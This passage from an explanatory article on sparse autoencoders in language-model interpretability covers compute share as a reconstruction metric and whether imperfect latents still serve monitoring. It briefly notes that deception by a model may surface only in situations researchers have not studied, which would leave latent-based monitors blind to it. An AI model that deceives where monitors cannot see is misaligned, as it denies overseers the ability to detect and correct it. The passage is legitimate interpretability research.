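An autoencoder could also do the opposite. Rare concepts contribute little to the squared error, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to learn latents for them. Gao and colleagues expect that representing GPT-4's state faithfully takes a very large number of latents, because the model's abilities are so broad. Without latents for rare subjects, the spliced model might lose the knowledge that separates a large model from a small one, or lose even more of it than the small model's loss would suggest.

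The average loss can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the spliced model with its smaller match token by token could, as could measuring the KL divergence of each from the clean large model. If the splice only blurs predictions, the spliced model should be closer to the large model than the smaller model is. Running ordinary benchmarks on the spliced model would be more informative still. EleutherAI considers them a better way to judge the damage but left that work for later.

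For the same reason, a compute share of 10 percent does not mean the autoencoder has captured 10 percent of the model's features. An autoencoder could miss half the features and still have a high compute share if those features are rarely needed.

### Useful despite the loss?

Using a sparse autoencoder doesn't require deploying the spliced model. To check whether a prompt has activated a latent for fraud, for example, a researcher can run the original model, pass the activation through the encoder, and read the latent, without changing the model's predictions. On this view, the compute share matters only to someone who wants to replace the model with its explanation, and an autoencoder with a compute share of only 10 percent could still be good for monitoring or for studying a narrow task.

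Gao and colleagues also say that the goal is to find features that are useful for applications, and they test their autoencoders in several other ways, including checking whether single latents match known concepts such as sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues complain that most work on autoencoders has measured progress by proxies whose practical relevance is unclear. Compute is a more intuitive unit than loss recovered, but it is still a measure of reconstruction accuracy. For any one model, it is a transformation of the delta loss, so it can't contain more information about usefulness than the delta loss does.

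Critics reply that poor reconstruction undermines the narrow uses too. If the latents can't reproduce the model's behavior on text in general, they may not be the quantities the model computes with. Success on a narrow task is weak evidence that they are, because almost any description fits a small enough set of inputs. For a single token in a single context, the activation never varies, so one could call that vector a "feature" and reconstruct it perfectly, but it would be useless for predicting what the model does elsewhere. This matters most for rare and dangerous behavior, such as deception, which may appear only in situations unlike the ones researchers have studied.

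How convincing this argument is depends on how models work internally. If a model relies on a few general mechanisms, a set of latents that works only in some cases has probably missed them. If the model is closer to a huge collection of separate rules of thumb, an autoencoder could describe some rules correctly and miss others, so a narrow explanation could still be correct for the cases it covers. Neither side has shown which description better fits large models.

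For monitoring, researchers can avoid the dispute by testing the latent directly, on new kinds of text and against a simple classifier trained on the same activations. The compute share is more relevant to claims about how completely an autoencoder describes a model. Whatever made GPT-4 better than a model with a tenth of the compute was either missing from the reconstruction or no longer helped after the splice, and researchers who study only the latents have no good way to find it.

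The share is also an upper limit on what people understand, since it assumes that they can interpret every latent perfectly. EleutherAI tested this assumption by asking Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to identify the active latents from written explanations, much as Bricken and colleagues had proposed for their stricter test. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 latents, of which about 50 are active at a time. Llama recognized fewer than half of the active latents. It rejected about 90 percent of the inactive ones, but still wrongly marked some 13,000 as active on each token. In preliminary experiments, replacing the encoder with such guesses almost completely destroyed the spliced model's performance.
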